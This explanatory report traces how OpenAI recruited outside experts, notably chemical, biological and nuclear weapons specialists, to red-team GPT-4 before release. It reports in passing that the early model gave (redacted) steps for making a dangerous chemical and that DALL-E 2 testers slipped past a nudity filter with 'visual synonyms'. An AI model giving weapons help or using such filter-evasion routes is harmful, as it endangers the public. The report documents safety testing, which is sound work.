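# How OpenAI recruited the weapons experts who tested GPT-4 before release

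## GPT-4's outside testing and the records it left

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. In the months before, OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts early access and asked them to look for ways the model could do harm. Some of them, the weapons testers, tried to find out whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

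OpenAI published a summary of the findings and the names of 41 testers, but almost nothing about how it had learned of them. To find out which circles the weapons testers came from and who first contacted whom, a reader has to piece together evidence from documents written for other purposes.

### The model, the tests and the dates

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text from the internet and from licensed collections. It then adjusted the model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the kinds of answer human raters prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives little more detail about how the company built the model. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the make-up of its training data or the hardware, citing competition and safety.

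OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers the risks more fully. A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI released this one with the model in March 2023, and it covers twelve areas of risk, including false statements, privacy, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. The pages on weapons focus on dual-use capabilities, which have legitimate uses but can also help people make weapons. For example, a program that helps a chemist plan the synthesis of a drug may help someone else plan that of a poison.

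OpenAI called the experts' work "red teaming". Strictly, the term means a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by a dedicated team that thinks like an attacker. OpenAI used it more loosely to include stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases where a system breaks, and called everyone who did any of this a red teamer. The company conceded that this usage could confuse people but kept it, partly to match the language it had used with the testers. The label "GPT-4 red teamer" therefore doesn't show that someone tested the model for weapons risks, since that person may have spent the whole engagement on gender stereotypes in Farsi or cheating in college essays.

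The testers worked with several versions of GPT-4. OpenAI describes two main ones in the system card. GPT-4-early, which testers saw first, could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch was the release version, further trained to be more helpful and less harmful. When prompted for a way to make a dangerous chemical at home with kitchen supplies, GPT-4-early gave steps, which OpenAI redacted, while GPT-4-launch apologized and refused. OpenAI left the raw model, before any fine-tuning, out of the comparison because domain experts had trouble getting useful results from it. The experts also had access to versions with safeguards still under development. OpenAI does not say that they tested GPT-4-launch itself, so their findings apply mainly to the earlier models.

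The dates that OpenAI and the testers have given fit into a short sequence:

- August 2022: GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins to recruit outside experts.
- Late August 2022: at least one OpenAI customer hears of a preview of an unnamed new model.
- Autumn 2022 to early 2023: outside experts test successive versions.
- 10 March 2023: OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch.
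- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

The usual figure for the length of the testing is six months. OpenAI used it for the time it spent on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch, and added in a footnote that some work on earlier saved versions of the model had begun sooner. August to mid-March is closer to seven months. OpenAI gave no date on which any expert started or stopped, so no one can be more precise than "about six months" for the group, or say much about how long a particular tester worked.

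### Four networks, and the difference between a tie and an introduction

People with the right knowledge to test a model for weapons risks could have reached OpenAI through several professional worlds. Four of them matter for GPT-4:

- The academic network consists of contact through published research, university groups and co-authors.
- The AI-safety network consists of people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, together with their funders.
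- The biodefense network takes in government, contractor and non-profit specialists in biological weapons and pandemic preparedness.
- The arms-control and security network takes in specialists in non-proliferation, defence and national-security policy who do not work mainly on biology.

These networks overlap, which causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a chemistry professor runs a laboratory with a grant from a charity that worries about AI catastrophe, and a defence analyst who once sat on a panel with her gives her name to OpenAI. Her university post puts her in the academic network, her grant in the AI-safety network, and the analyst's recommendation in the arms-control and security network. Only the recommendation is her route of contact, the path by which OpenAI reached her. It is also the least likely of the three to leave a public trace, because her university's website lists her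 post and the charity may publish its grants, but the recommendation may be recorded only in an email.

A tester's interests can be a poor guide to how OpenAI recruited them, as Nathan Labenz's case shows. Labenz co-founded Waymark, a company that makes video-editing software. He explained how he first got access to GPT-4 in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from about two weeks after the release. Waymark had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year. In early 2022 it began paying a couple of thousand dollars a month for a support plan, and Labenz started sending OpenAI detailed feedback on its products. In late August someone tipped the company off about a customer preview, and an email invitation followed. Labenz also said he had been reading "Eliezer" for 15 years, evidently Eliezer Yudkowsky,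 a well-known writer on catastrophic AI risk. A researcher who knew only of that interest might have assumed he was recruited through the AI-safety network. By his own account, the first contact came through Waymark's business with OpenAI, a route that none of the four networks covers.

OpenAI wrote a few sentences about how it recruited testers in general. It "reached out to researchers and industry professionals", so the company generally made the first approach. It chose people for prior research or experience in a risk area. It also acknowledged that its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", which suggests it relied heavily on academic and industry contacts. That pattern describes the group as a whole and can't be assumed to apply to any single tester, especially a specialist in nuclear materials or nerve agents whose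 colleagues may rarely publish alongside computer scientists.

### The kinds of record

The system card is the best evidence that weapons testing took place and of what it covered. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had sought expertise in chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risks, among other fields, and that testing covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The card ends with the 41 testers' names in alphabetical order, without employers or tasks. Nothing in it connects a name to the weapons findings, which OpenAI attributes to "red teamers". In a second list, OpenAI thanks 14 people for comments on drafts, several of them known for work on security policy. Only one of them, Sam Manning, is also listed as a tester. OpenAI has edited the file since first publishing it. The current copy includes thanks to an engineer for reporting a flaw that involves DALL-E 3, an image generator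 that came out later in 2023. The testers' names match those in the technical report.

The technical report's closing pages credit OpenAI's employees by task. They list Lama Ahmad as lead of the expert red-teaming programme, and Sarah Shoker as the only person under red teaming on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. These credits are good evidence of who did the work inside the company but weak evidence of who proposed it, since the person who ran a task may not have had the idea for it.

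Press interviews supply some of what OpenAI left out. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen testers for *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, and listed 14 of them with their employers and specialities. Testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour, so a typical fee would have been between $1,000 and $4,000. For most of them this was a small consulting job done alongside other work, but Labenz told his podcast audience that he had put other projects aside and tested the model full-time for two months. Murgia did not report how OpenAI had reached any of the 14. Her list includes only one chemist, Andrew White of the University of Rochester, and several people who study security or defence, but she identified no one on it as a biologist or a nuclear specialist.

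Employers sometimes confirm that one of their staff tested the model. University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) describes White as someone OpenAI paid to try to make the system "do something bad". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that its senior fellow Heather Frase had tested the model's potential to aid crime, but its notice summarises Murgia's article and so isn't independent confirmation of it. Neither page explains how the tester and OpenAI first came into contact. Employers have much more reason to publicise that OpenAI wanted one of their people than to record who made the introduction.

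The testers' own accounts are the only records that regularly include information about how they were recruited, but outsiders can seldom check them. In *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, Freedman described early access to GPT-4 through a small programme that OpenAI did not advertise. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered even the programme's existence. OpenAI later released them from it, but she noted that she had no proof "beyond my word". She put the number of researchers at perhaps five to ten, far below OpenAI's figure of more than 50, and her name is not among the 41. She may have been describing a separate arrangement, or only the part of the larger effort that she could see. Her account of the secrecy is still credible, because Labenz independently recalled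 that he received the model under a code name and had to guess it was GPT-4.

OpenAI explained its methods in later papers. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote that internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, and that the priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. All four authors are credited with evaluation work on GPT-4, so they were well placed to know. But the paper appeared 20 months after the release, and the statement about internal teams describes usual practice, not GPT-4 specifically. Readers can also use later system cards to identify testers who returned. For example, Ciel Qi is on both GPT-4's list of testers and the long list in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a successor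 model.

The public record is thin partly by design. On the page for the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers it set up later, OpenAI warned applicants that their work might remain confidential indefinitely. Ahmad and colleagues gave another reason for caution, which is especially relevant to weapons. The methods testers discover can help people misuse a model, so a developer has to control who learns of them. That is a good enough reason to withhold prompts and results, but it does less to explain the silence about how testers and the company first met, since those details wouldn't help anyone make a poison.

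### Grading the evidence

Claims about who recruited whom fall into three grades.

- Stated: a participant or OpenAI has said so, in public or to a journalist.
- Inferred: documented ties, such as a shared employer, a joint paper or a grant, make the claim likely, but nobody involved has confirmed it.
- Unknown: no statement exists in the public record, and the ties are missing or point in several directions.

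The records include explicit statements that White was a paid tester and that Labenz first got access through a customer account. Murgia's list includes a professor and a junior researcher from the same institute in Valencia. It is reasonable to infer that contact with one led to the other, but a single email could disprove this. The explicit statements are not proof either. People are reliable about how an invitation reached them but much less so about why the company picked them, which they may only have guessed.

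The third grade will be the most common, because for most of the 41 named testers, no public source shows how OpenAI came into contact with them. OpenAI counted more than 50 experts, so it did not name at least ten others who took part. Some of them may have been weapons testers.

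## How weapons came onto OpenAI's test list, 2018 to August 2022

OpenAI did not say in its published accounts of GPT-4 who first proposed testing the model on weapons. The documents point to a handful of policy researchers on its staff, who had reviewed the risks of earlier models and had recently begun giving unreleased ones to outsiders. They also point to Sarah Shoker, a staff specialist in international security and the only person OpenAI credited with the red teaming on non-proliferation. The practice of using outside testers probably came from the researchers, and Shoker probably did much to shape the weapons testing. Any of them could have had the idea first, as could someone not named in the credits.

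### An early survey of malicious uses

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published five years before GPT-4, described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm. Three of its 26 authors were OpenAI employees: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. He later joined OpenAI and worked on GPT-4.

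Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, a period that ended a few weeks before GPT-4's release. They sorted the threats into three domains. Digital threats included automated hacking and phishing emails tailored to each victim. Physical threats came from drones, robots and autonomous weapons, and political threats from surveillance and propaganda. In none of their scenarios does an AI system help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They came closest in the chapter on physical attacks, where they pointed out that anyone planning a drone attack also needs something dangerous for the drone to carry, and that governments already restricted explosives and were starting to restrict acids. They mentioned biology in a note on publishing, where they called the debate over gain-of-function research a good model for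 AI. In that research, scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to study the threat it poses, and they have long argued about how much to disclose.

The choice of threats probably reflects who attended the workshop that led to the report. The workshop was held in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A meeting with more virologists and chemists might well have produced a different list.

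Much of the reasoning does apply to weapons of mass destruction. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI lowers the cost and skill an attack requires, so more people can carry one out. Their example was a long-range rifle that aims itself. The GPT-4 tests grew out of a similar worry about laboratory procedures, that a chatbot might make up for the training a would-be poisoner lacks.

The 2018 report also recommended much of what OpenAI later did. It called for AI developers to make extensive use of red teaming, a practice borrowed from computer security, and for a wider range of specialists, including national security experts, to join the discussion. So by 2018 people at or close to OpenAI had endorsed red teaming, though they had not applied it to biology or chemistry. Brundage later worked on GPT-4, but Clark, Page and Amodei do not appear in its credits. Clark and Amodei had by then left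 OpenAI to help found Anthropic, a rival developer.

### From risk reviews to outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues dated OpenAI's external red teaming of major releases to DALL-E 2, an image generator launched in spring 2022. In a footnote, they said that "preliminary risk assessments" for two earlier systems, the text model GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, had laid the groundwork for bringing in outsiders.

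Testers of DALL-E 2 found that they could get round the ban on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", requests for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it released the system. This is a typical red-teaming result, but it depends on how pictures look and doesn't suggest that anyone was thinking about weapons such as nerve agents.

Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry wrote OpenAI's account of DALL-E 2's risks, and OpenAI later credited all five with work on GPT-4's system card. Sastry also co-wrote the GPT-3 and Codex papers, and Mishkin, Krueger and Brundage helped write a 2022 framework for analysing the hazards of models that write code. So when GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI had a small group of people who had reviewed models' risks before, and some of them had given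 outsiders access to an unreleased model only months earlier.

Their experience explains much of why GPT-4 had outside testers, but much less of why those testers looked at radiological weapons.

### Two official reasons, and a better one

In the system card, OpenAI said it chose the test areas based on factors including risks already observed in language models and other AI systems, and fields where users were becoming more interested in applying language models.

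Risks already observed are a good explanation for much of the list. On disinformation, for instance, OpenAI cited research in which people found political appeals written by GPT-3 nearly as persuasive as those written by humans. In the section on weapons, OpenAI cited sources for its definitions and for its use of the term "red teaming", but no earlier case of an AI system that helped with a weapon. It may have had such a case in mind, since the phrase "AI systems" is broad enough to include specialised scientific software as well as chatbots, but it did not name one.

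User interest more plausibly explains why chemistry and biology were on the test list, since students and researchers had obvious uses for a model that could explain a reaction or summarise a paper. It doesn't easily explain why nuclear weapons were. Some users may well have asked earlier models how to build a bomb, but OpenAI wrote of interest in "the application of language models", which seems to describe customers with a use for the product more than people testing its limits.

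OpenAI came closer to an explanation in the main text of the technical report, where it wrote that GPT-4 posed many of the same risks as smaller models but that its new capabilities "lead to new risk surfaces". It said it engaged experts partly because some high-risk areas "require niche expertise to evaluate". On this account, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on weapons because it expected the model to know more science than its predecessors, and its own staff could not tell whether a plausible-sounding recipe would work.

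This fits the later description by Ahmad and colleagues, who explained that a company can choose test areas by threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might cause what harm, and to whom. Staff consider where early evaluations lead them to expect stronger capabilities, where earlier models had problems with content rules, and how people are likely to use the system. Internal teams usually choose first because they see the early results before anyone else.

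The GPT-4 technical report includes results that could have prompted OpenAI to add weapons to its test list. On the semifinal exam of the 2020 USA Biology Olympiad, GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150, at or above the 99th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 43, at about the 32nd. On the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American students take for college credit, GPT-4 got a 4 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 got a 2. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training, its initial training on text, and that later training on human feedback made little difference. Staff could therefore have seen the improvement in science as soon as pre-training ended, but OpenAI did not say whether anyone ran these exams before it chose the test areas.

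The natural sciences were a stated priority for GPT-4, which is not quite the same as making weapons a priority. In their 2024 table of possible test areas, Ahmad and colleagues listed the natural sciences separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the natural sciences they included the danger that people would rely on wrong answers where the stakes are high, a concern about ordinary users who mean no harm. OpenAI may have first wanted scientists to find out how much GPT-4 knew, then added weapons as the most dangerous use of that knowledge. That would explain the inclusion of chemistry and biology better than that of nuclear warheads and dirty bombs, where the obstacle is mostly material that nobody can buy.

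It is also unclear whether biorisk and nuclear risks were on the list when OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, or whether OpenAI added one or both that autumn. It published its list of the testers' fields in March 2023, when the work was over. It described an iterative process in which staff began with a hypothesis about which areas carried the most risk, tested those areas, and adjusted as they went.

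### Who did what inside OpenAI

The technical report's credits have no heading for policy research, but most of the people who worked on the model's wider risks are listed under the system card or one of the evaluations. Five of them are the most relevant here.

| Person | Credited work on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lama Ahmad | Led the expert red-teaming and adversarial testing programme; safety and policy evaluations; internal adversarial testing; system card analysis |
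| Sandhini Agarwal | Co-led the system card; led launch safety; safety and policy evaluations; system card analysis; pre-training data; text of the paper and blog post |
| Gretchen Krueger | Co-led the system card; safety and policy evaluations; internal adversarial testing; system card analysis; text of the paper and blog post |
| Miles Brundage | Analysis of overreliance; internal adversarial testing; system card analysis; text of the paper and blog post |
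| Sarah Shoker | Red teaming on non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security; forecasting of acceleration; internal adversarial testing; system card analysis; data for later training |

Ahmad ran the programme that the weapons testers joined, and Agarwal and Krueger were responsible for the document that reported the results. All three could put a subject on the list or keep it off.

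The credits give no positive reason to think that Brundage suggested testing for weapons, though he is an obvious candidate because he had the longest public record on malicious uses of AI. His only specific credit is for overreliance, the tendency of users to trust a model more than they should. His other credits are general ones that he shared with dozens of colleagues. He may still have suggested the subject, since a senior researcher can do that in a meeting and leave the work to others.

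OpenAI gave clearer role labels in the credits for its next project, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists Agarwal as policy research lead, Ahmad as red teaming lead and Brundage among the policy researchers. Shoker is not on that list. The labels describe a later project with its own risks, but they support treating Agarwal, Ahmad and Brundage as policy researchers when they worked on GPT-4 a few months earlier.

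Shoker wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, a post from early 2026, that she joined OpenAI in 2021, led its Geopolitics Team for about three years, worked on two other teams and left in June 2025. She must therefore have taken over the Geopolitics Team by about mid-2022, and she had been at the company for at least seven months when recruitment for GPT-4 began. An author page on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes her team's subject as the effect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, on international security and global stability.

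Her other specific credit on GPT-4, for forecasting acceleration, concerned the risk that a new release would speed up the race among AI developers. Shoker also recalled that colleagues often asked for her feedback on the company's rules for military use. In 2021 those rules banned all military use, and OpenAI did not relax them until 2024. So the company had a policy that touched on weapons, and a staff member whom colleagues consulted about it, before GPT-4 existed.

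She also spoke publicly about the weapons section. Two weeks after the release, Gaulkin (2023) noted in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the section contained few specific examples. He quoted a tweet in which Shoker explained that "the goal was to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors". Her explanation suggests that she helped decide what went into the section. Gaulkin also reported that "the OpenAI researchers who ran the proliferation tests" were unavailable for comment. The plural "researchers" suggests that Shoker may have had colleagues in this work whom the credits do not identify.

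### The vocabulary of arms control

The weapons section reads differently from the rest of the system card. OpenAI headed it "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons", using the term diplomats and arms-control officials use for the spread of weapons to countries or groups that didn't have them. A footnote gives NATO's definition, which covers attempts by governments or anyone else to make, acquire, hold or move nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, the means of delivering them, or the materials that go into them. The footnote also mentions the three main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Gaulkin thought this might be the first Silicon Valley product announcement to cite the NATO definition.

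The section's definition of dual use also suggests that whoever wrote it knew how governments restrict trade in sensitive equipment. OpenAI defined the term as having "both commercial and military or proliferation applications", wording that comes from US export control, where it describes goods that a company may need a licence to sell abroad. Brundage and colleagues had used "dual-use" much more loosely in 2018, to mean that people could put AI, like human intelligence, to civilian or military ends and, more broadly, to good or bad ones. A policy researcher working from the 2018 report would probably have used that broader sense.

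OpenAI's argument reflects the same knowledge. It wrote that a would-be attacker needs not only information but also materials and laboratory equipment that export controls and licensing rules make hard to get. The testers also checked whether GPT-4 could identify companies more likely to break US export restrictions, a question that someone who knew only the chemistry might not think to ask.

The section's wording shows less influence from specialists in pandemics and biodefense. It mentions changes that make a pathogen more dangerous and compounds that could harm whole populations, but it does not discuss pandemics. OpenAI's list of the testers' fields does include "biorisk", a word common among people who work on catastrophic biological threats. One person may have drawn up the list and another written the section, or the same person may have used a short label in one place and formal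 language in the other.

This is evidence about who wrote the section and possibly about who designed the tests, but it is weaker evidence about where the original idea came from. The section was written after months of testing, with reports from outside experts available, and some of its vocabulary may come from those experts. Even so, the inclusion of nuclear and radiological weapons is easier to explain if a security specialist had a say in the list. Security specialists treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a standard set, so one would be unlikely to test for two of them and leave out the others.

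### Who could have pushed first

Of the policy researchers, Ahmad, Agarwal and Krueger have the strongest claim to having suggested weapons. They led the testing programme and the system card, and Ahmad and Krueger had just been through a similar exercise with DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that, as a general practice, OpenAI's internal teams made the first decisions about test areas. If that happened with GPT-4, these three were probably among the people who decided. But their credits show responsibility for the whole list, not who thought of any one item.

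The case for Shoker is narrower and more direct. She had the relevant expertise, she already worked at OpenAI, she has the only credit for non-proliferation, and the language of the weapons section suits her field. But the credits would look the same if Ahmad or Agarwal had decided in August 2022 that GPT-4 needed testing on weapons, because they would very likely have turned to her, as head of the Geopolitics Team.

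The two groups may also have been less separate than they appear. An undated OpenAI advertisement, which survives as a repost on a job board, described a geopolitics position as a policy research post and asked for expertise in emerging technologies and international security. The person hired would join a team of lawyers, economists, engineers and political scientists who studied the company's impacts. A repost is weak evidence, and it may describe a later arrangement. But if the teams worked that closely in 2022, the idea could have come out of a conversation that nobody recorded.

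Trust-and-safety staff, who write the rules for users and watch for abuse, are less likely to have added weapons to the test list. Dave Willner led the group, and his colleagues monitored how people used OpenAI's products, so they were well placed to notice the "user interest" that the company gave as a reason for its choices. But the system card covers their usual concerns outside its weapons section. OpenAI put its examples about making a dangerous chemical at home and killing as many people as possible with a dollar under "harmful content", and the policy categories it listed as examples for automatic measurement were hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. The weapons section is mostly about how much an answer would help a determined person who already has a search engine, whereas trust-and-safety staff judge whether an answer breaks the rules.

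OpenAI's leaders must at least have agreed to the programme, since it gave outsiders access to the company's most valuable unreleased product. The credits list Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and three others under "additional contributions", without details of what any of them did. Gaulkin quoted Altman as saying "we are a little bit scared of this", but he was talking about the technology in general, around the time of the release and more than half a year after recruitment began. The remark shows that he wanted the public to know he took the dangers seriously, but it isn't evidence that he asked anyone to test for nerve agents.

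OpenAI also had no obvious industry practice to follow. John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he did not think he had seen whole paragraphs on risks like these written about any other specific system, although policy papers had discussed them as a future threat. So somebody at OpenAI probably had to argue for adding weapons to the list, or at least suggest it.

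Nobody has publicly claimed the idea, but we can infer little from that. Shoker wrote that she was drawing only on publicly available reporting, and her post does not discuss how the GPT-4 tests began. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said that one reason he was leaving was to have more freedom to publish. People who feel bound by confidentiality, or are used to it, may never say who spoke up at a planning meeting in the summer of 2022.

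An outside expert, rather than an employee, may have added weapons to the list. Ahmad and colleagues noted that outside experts often broaden the areas a company first chose, and OpenAI was recruiting people who knew about weapons from August 2022 onwards. A chemist hired to find out what GPT-4 knew about molecules could have pointed out that some of them were poisons, and an analyst of military technology could have asked why nobody was looking at nuclear material.

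## The testers with chemical, biological and nuclear expertise, autumn 2022

Three of the testers OpenAI named probably tested GPT-4 on chemical or nuclear weapons: Andrew White, a chemical engineer; Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in defence against chemical weapons; and Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer. White has publicly described his work and how OpenAI found him. For Kaszeta and Hecla, the only evidence is their names on OpenAI's list, their specialities and one sentence in a magazine article. OpenAI also sought experts in "biorisk", but did not say who tested the model on biology.

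### Reading the list of names

The system card lists 13 fields in which OpenAI mainly looked for testers. Three of them, chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risks, are obviously connected with weapons. The technical report gives only four examples: long-term AI alignment risks, cybersecurity, biorisk and international security. The last of these isn't among the system card's 13 fields. OpenAI seems to have used these labels loosely, so they are a poor guide to how many people worked on each subject. It also counted people with lived experience of a problem as experts, along with those who had professional knowledge.

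OpenAI's list names 41 testers and leaves out at least ten others. Murgia gave the occupations of 14 of the 41. Kaszeta and Hecla are on the list but not among those 14. Neither OpenAI nor Murgia gave the occupations of the other 25. Other weapons specialists could be among those 25 or among the testers OpenAI did not name.

Several of the names are also common enough that matching one to a scientist who shares it would be a guess. But White's university confirmed that he was the tester. Kaszeta and Hecla have unusual surnames, and their specialities match what a journalist learned about the team.

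### Andrew White

White was an associate professor at the University of Rochester when OpenAI contacted him. He trained in statistical mechanics, which uses the statistics of many moving parts to explain how a gas, a liquid or a protein behaves. According to the university, his group uses experiments, molecular simulations and machine learning to design new materials. Murgia described him as a computational chemist with an interest in drug design. None of this is weapons work, but someone who designs drugs on a computer can often tell whether a suggested poison makes chemical sense.

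Andrew White described the recruitment in an interview with Nathan Labenz, whom he had first met on the GPT-4 team. The interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, was recorded more than two years after the testing began.

White traced his interest in AI to a 2019 sabbatical at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute was running a programme on machine learning in the physical sciences. He recalled meeting Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Facebook, and a scientist from Google. Rose-Hulman (2024), the engineering college where White took his first degree, published a profile of him that gives much the same account. Neither account mentions anyone from OpenAI at the institute. Afterwards White wrote an online textbook on deep learning for molecules and materials,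 and taught a course from it.

White had already used OpenAI's software. He and Glen Hocky, a researcher at New York University, were trying to use voice commands to control VMD, a program chemists use to look at simulations of moving molecules. VMD's scripts use Tcl, a programming language that hardly anyone White knew had learned. When his group needed a script, they would search the web, copy what they could and email friends. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, could write it for them. White and Hocky published a position paper of two or three pages in the journal *Digital Discovery* on how language models might change their field, and White promoted it on Twitter.

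According to White, some people at OpenAI were then thinking about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety. They looked for researchers who worked on both language models and chemistry, and found what he called "a very short list of people". He and Hocky were on it, and in August 2022 OpenAI asked them to take part.

Two other accounts support this date. OpenAI said it began recruiting in the same month, so White would have been among the first people it approached. His university reported that he had used early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, a plausible delay of a few weeks between an invitation and access to a secret model.

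OpenAI asked White to test the risks of using GPT-4 in chemistry, according to the Rose-Hulman profile. The show notes for *Automating Science*, a later interview on the Latent Space podcast, describe his task similarly. White recalled asking the model how to make nerve gas. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reported that OpenAI had hired people with chemistry expertise to stop the chatbot giving instructions for a chemical weapon. It did not name them, but the purpose matches White's account.

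His explanation of why OpenAI picked him is a little less certain, since he was describing other people's thinking two years later. But the recruiters may well have told him how they got his name, and the explanation fits OpenAI's statement that it chose testers for prior research or experience in a risk area. Several of the policy researchers behind GPT-4's system card, including Krueger and Brundage, had also helped write OpenAI's paper on Codex, so one of them could easily have read the article about chemists using that system. White did not name the people who contacted him, so this is a guess.

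This report therefore classes White's route of contact as stated. OpenAI approached him because of research he had published with a colleague at another university, so the contact counts as part of the academic network. He mentioned no introduction from an AI-safety organisation or anyone who worked on weapons.

White's account also bears on who first thought of testing for weapons. If he is right, people at OpenAI were worried about all four kinds of weapon in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, before they wrote to him. He is then unlikely to have been the outsider who alerted the company to the danger. The idea would have come, that month or earlier, from inside OpenAI, or at least from someone who advised it before the testers arrived. But White may have used a phrase he picked up later to describe a narrower worry about chemistry. He remarked that people in AI safety use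 the acronym for the four kinds of weapon a great deal, and by the time of the interview he had also tested o1, a later OpenAI model.

Hocky is not among the 41 named testers. He may have turned the invitation down or taken part without OpenAI naming him. Either way, OpenAI approached at least one scientist for this work whose name it never published.

### Dan Kaszeta

Kaszeta is best known for his work on defence against chemical weapons, and he has written a history of nerve agents, the family of poisons that includes sarin and VX.

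The link to weapons testing comes from Gaulkin, who reported that some testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in nuclear warhead verification, but did not name them. Kaszeta fits the mention of chemical weapons better than White, who came to the subject from computational chemistry. Gaulkin also referred separately to a tester who had connected the model to other tools and generated new chemical compounds. That was evidently White, so the chemical weapons specialist was probably someone else. It is also hard to see why else OpenAI would have engaged someone with Kaszeta's background. This evidence strongly suggests that Kaszeta tested GPT-4 on chemical weapons, but does not confirm it.

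White, a computational chemist, could check whether the atoms in a proposed reaction added up, but he might miss mistakes that a defence specialist could have noticed. Someone who had studied real weapons programmes could judge whether the model correctly explained why governments and terrorists had succeeded or failed at making a poison in quantity and spreading it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could describe past attempts at proliferation that had succeeded, and a historian of nerve agents would have been a natural person to ask about those descriptions.

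Neither OpenAI nor Gaulkin explained how the company reached Kaszeta. Kaszeta's profession puts him in the arms-control and security network, so Sarah Shoker, OpenAI's specialist in international security, could have known of him or asked a colleague for a name. He also writes books for the public, so an employee with no contacts in arms control could have looked up who writes about nerve agents and emailed him.

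### Jake Hecla

Hecla's background is better documented. An undated author's note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers, describes him as a graduate student in nuclear engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had worked on "zero-knowledge warhead verification". These methods let an inspector under a disarmament treaty confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design, which the country that owns it wants to keep secret.

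At Berkeley he worked on gamma-ray imaging, which locates radioactive material, and on detecting antineutrinos, particles that a working reactor emits and that can be used to monitor what it is doing. He also belonged to the university's Nuclear Policy Working Group, which analysed how new technologies might affect strategic stability, meaning how well rival nuclear powers can avoid a war that neither wants. In his spare time he helped a charity that supports communities near Chernobyl.

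Few people have worked on warhead verification, so Gaulkin's mention of a tester with that expertise almost certainly refers to Hecla. However, Gaulkin was writing for the magazine that had printed the note, and he could have seen Hecla's name on OpenAI's list and taken the speciality from the note. If so, his sentence would help to confirm which Hecla was the tester, but it would not be independent evidence of what Hecla tested. Gaulkin did contact some of the testers, who gave him no details of specific tests.

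In a footnote to the weapons section, OpenAI remarked that the model repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Somebody with a good knowledge of radiation must have noticed this. Hecla would have known enough to do so, and Kaszeta might have too, since specialists in chemical defence often deal with radiological hazards.

How he and OpenAI came into contact is also unknown. His work with the policy group overlapped with Shoker's field, so an introduction through arms-control circles is plausible, but the overlap doesn't show that they had ever met. Another possible connection is Dan Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher who also tested GPT-4 and whom Murgia listed under the same university. Berkeley has tens of thousands of students, so the shared affiliation is weak evidence that either man recommended the other.

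### More than one kind of search

White described a search for people who worked on language models and chemistry. It would not have led OpenAI to Kaszeta or Hecla, since neither man was known for work on language models. OpenAI must have found them another way, perhaps by looking for knowledge of weapons and accepting that the person might never have used a chatbot. This would have been reasonable, because recruitment began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Very few people at that time knew about both language models and weapons, and there may have been no one who knew about both language models and warhead verification.

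White's case supports OpenAI's own suggestion that it relied on academic and industry contacts. Kaszeta and Hecla did related work on the same project, but that doesn't show that OpenAI recruited them the same way. Even if OpenAI found White through a journal article, it may have found the other two through a security specialist on its own staff.

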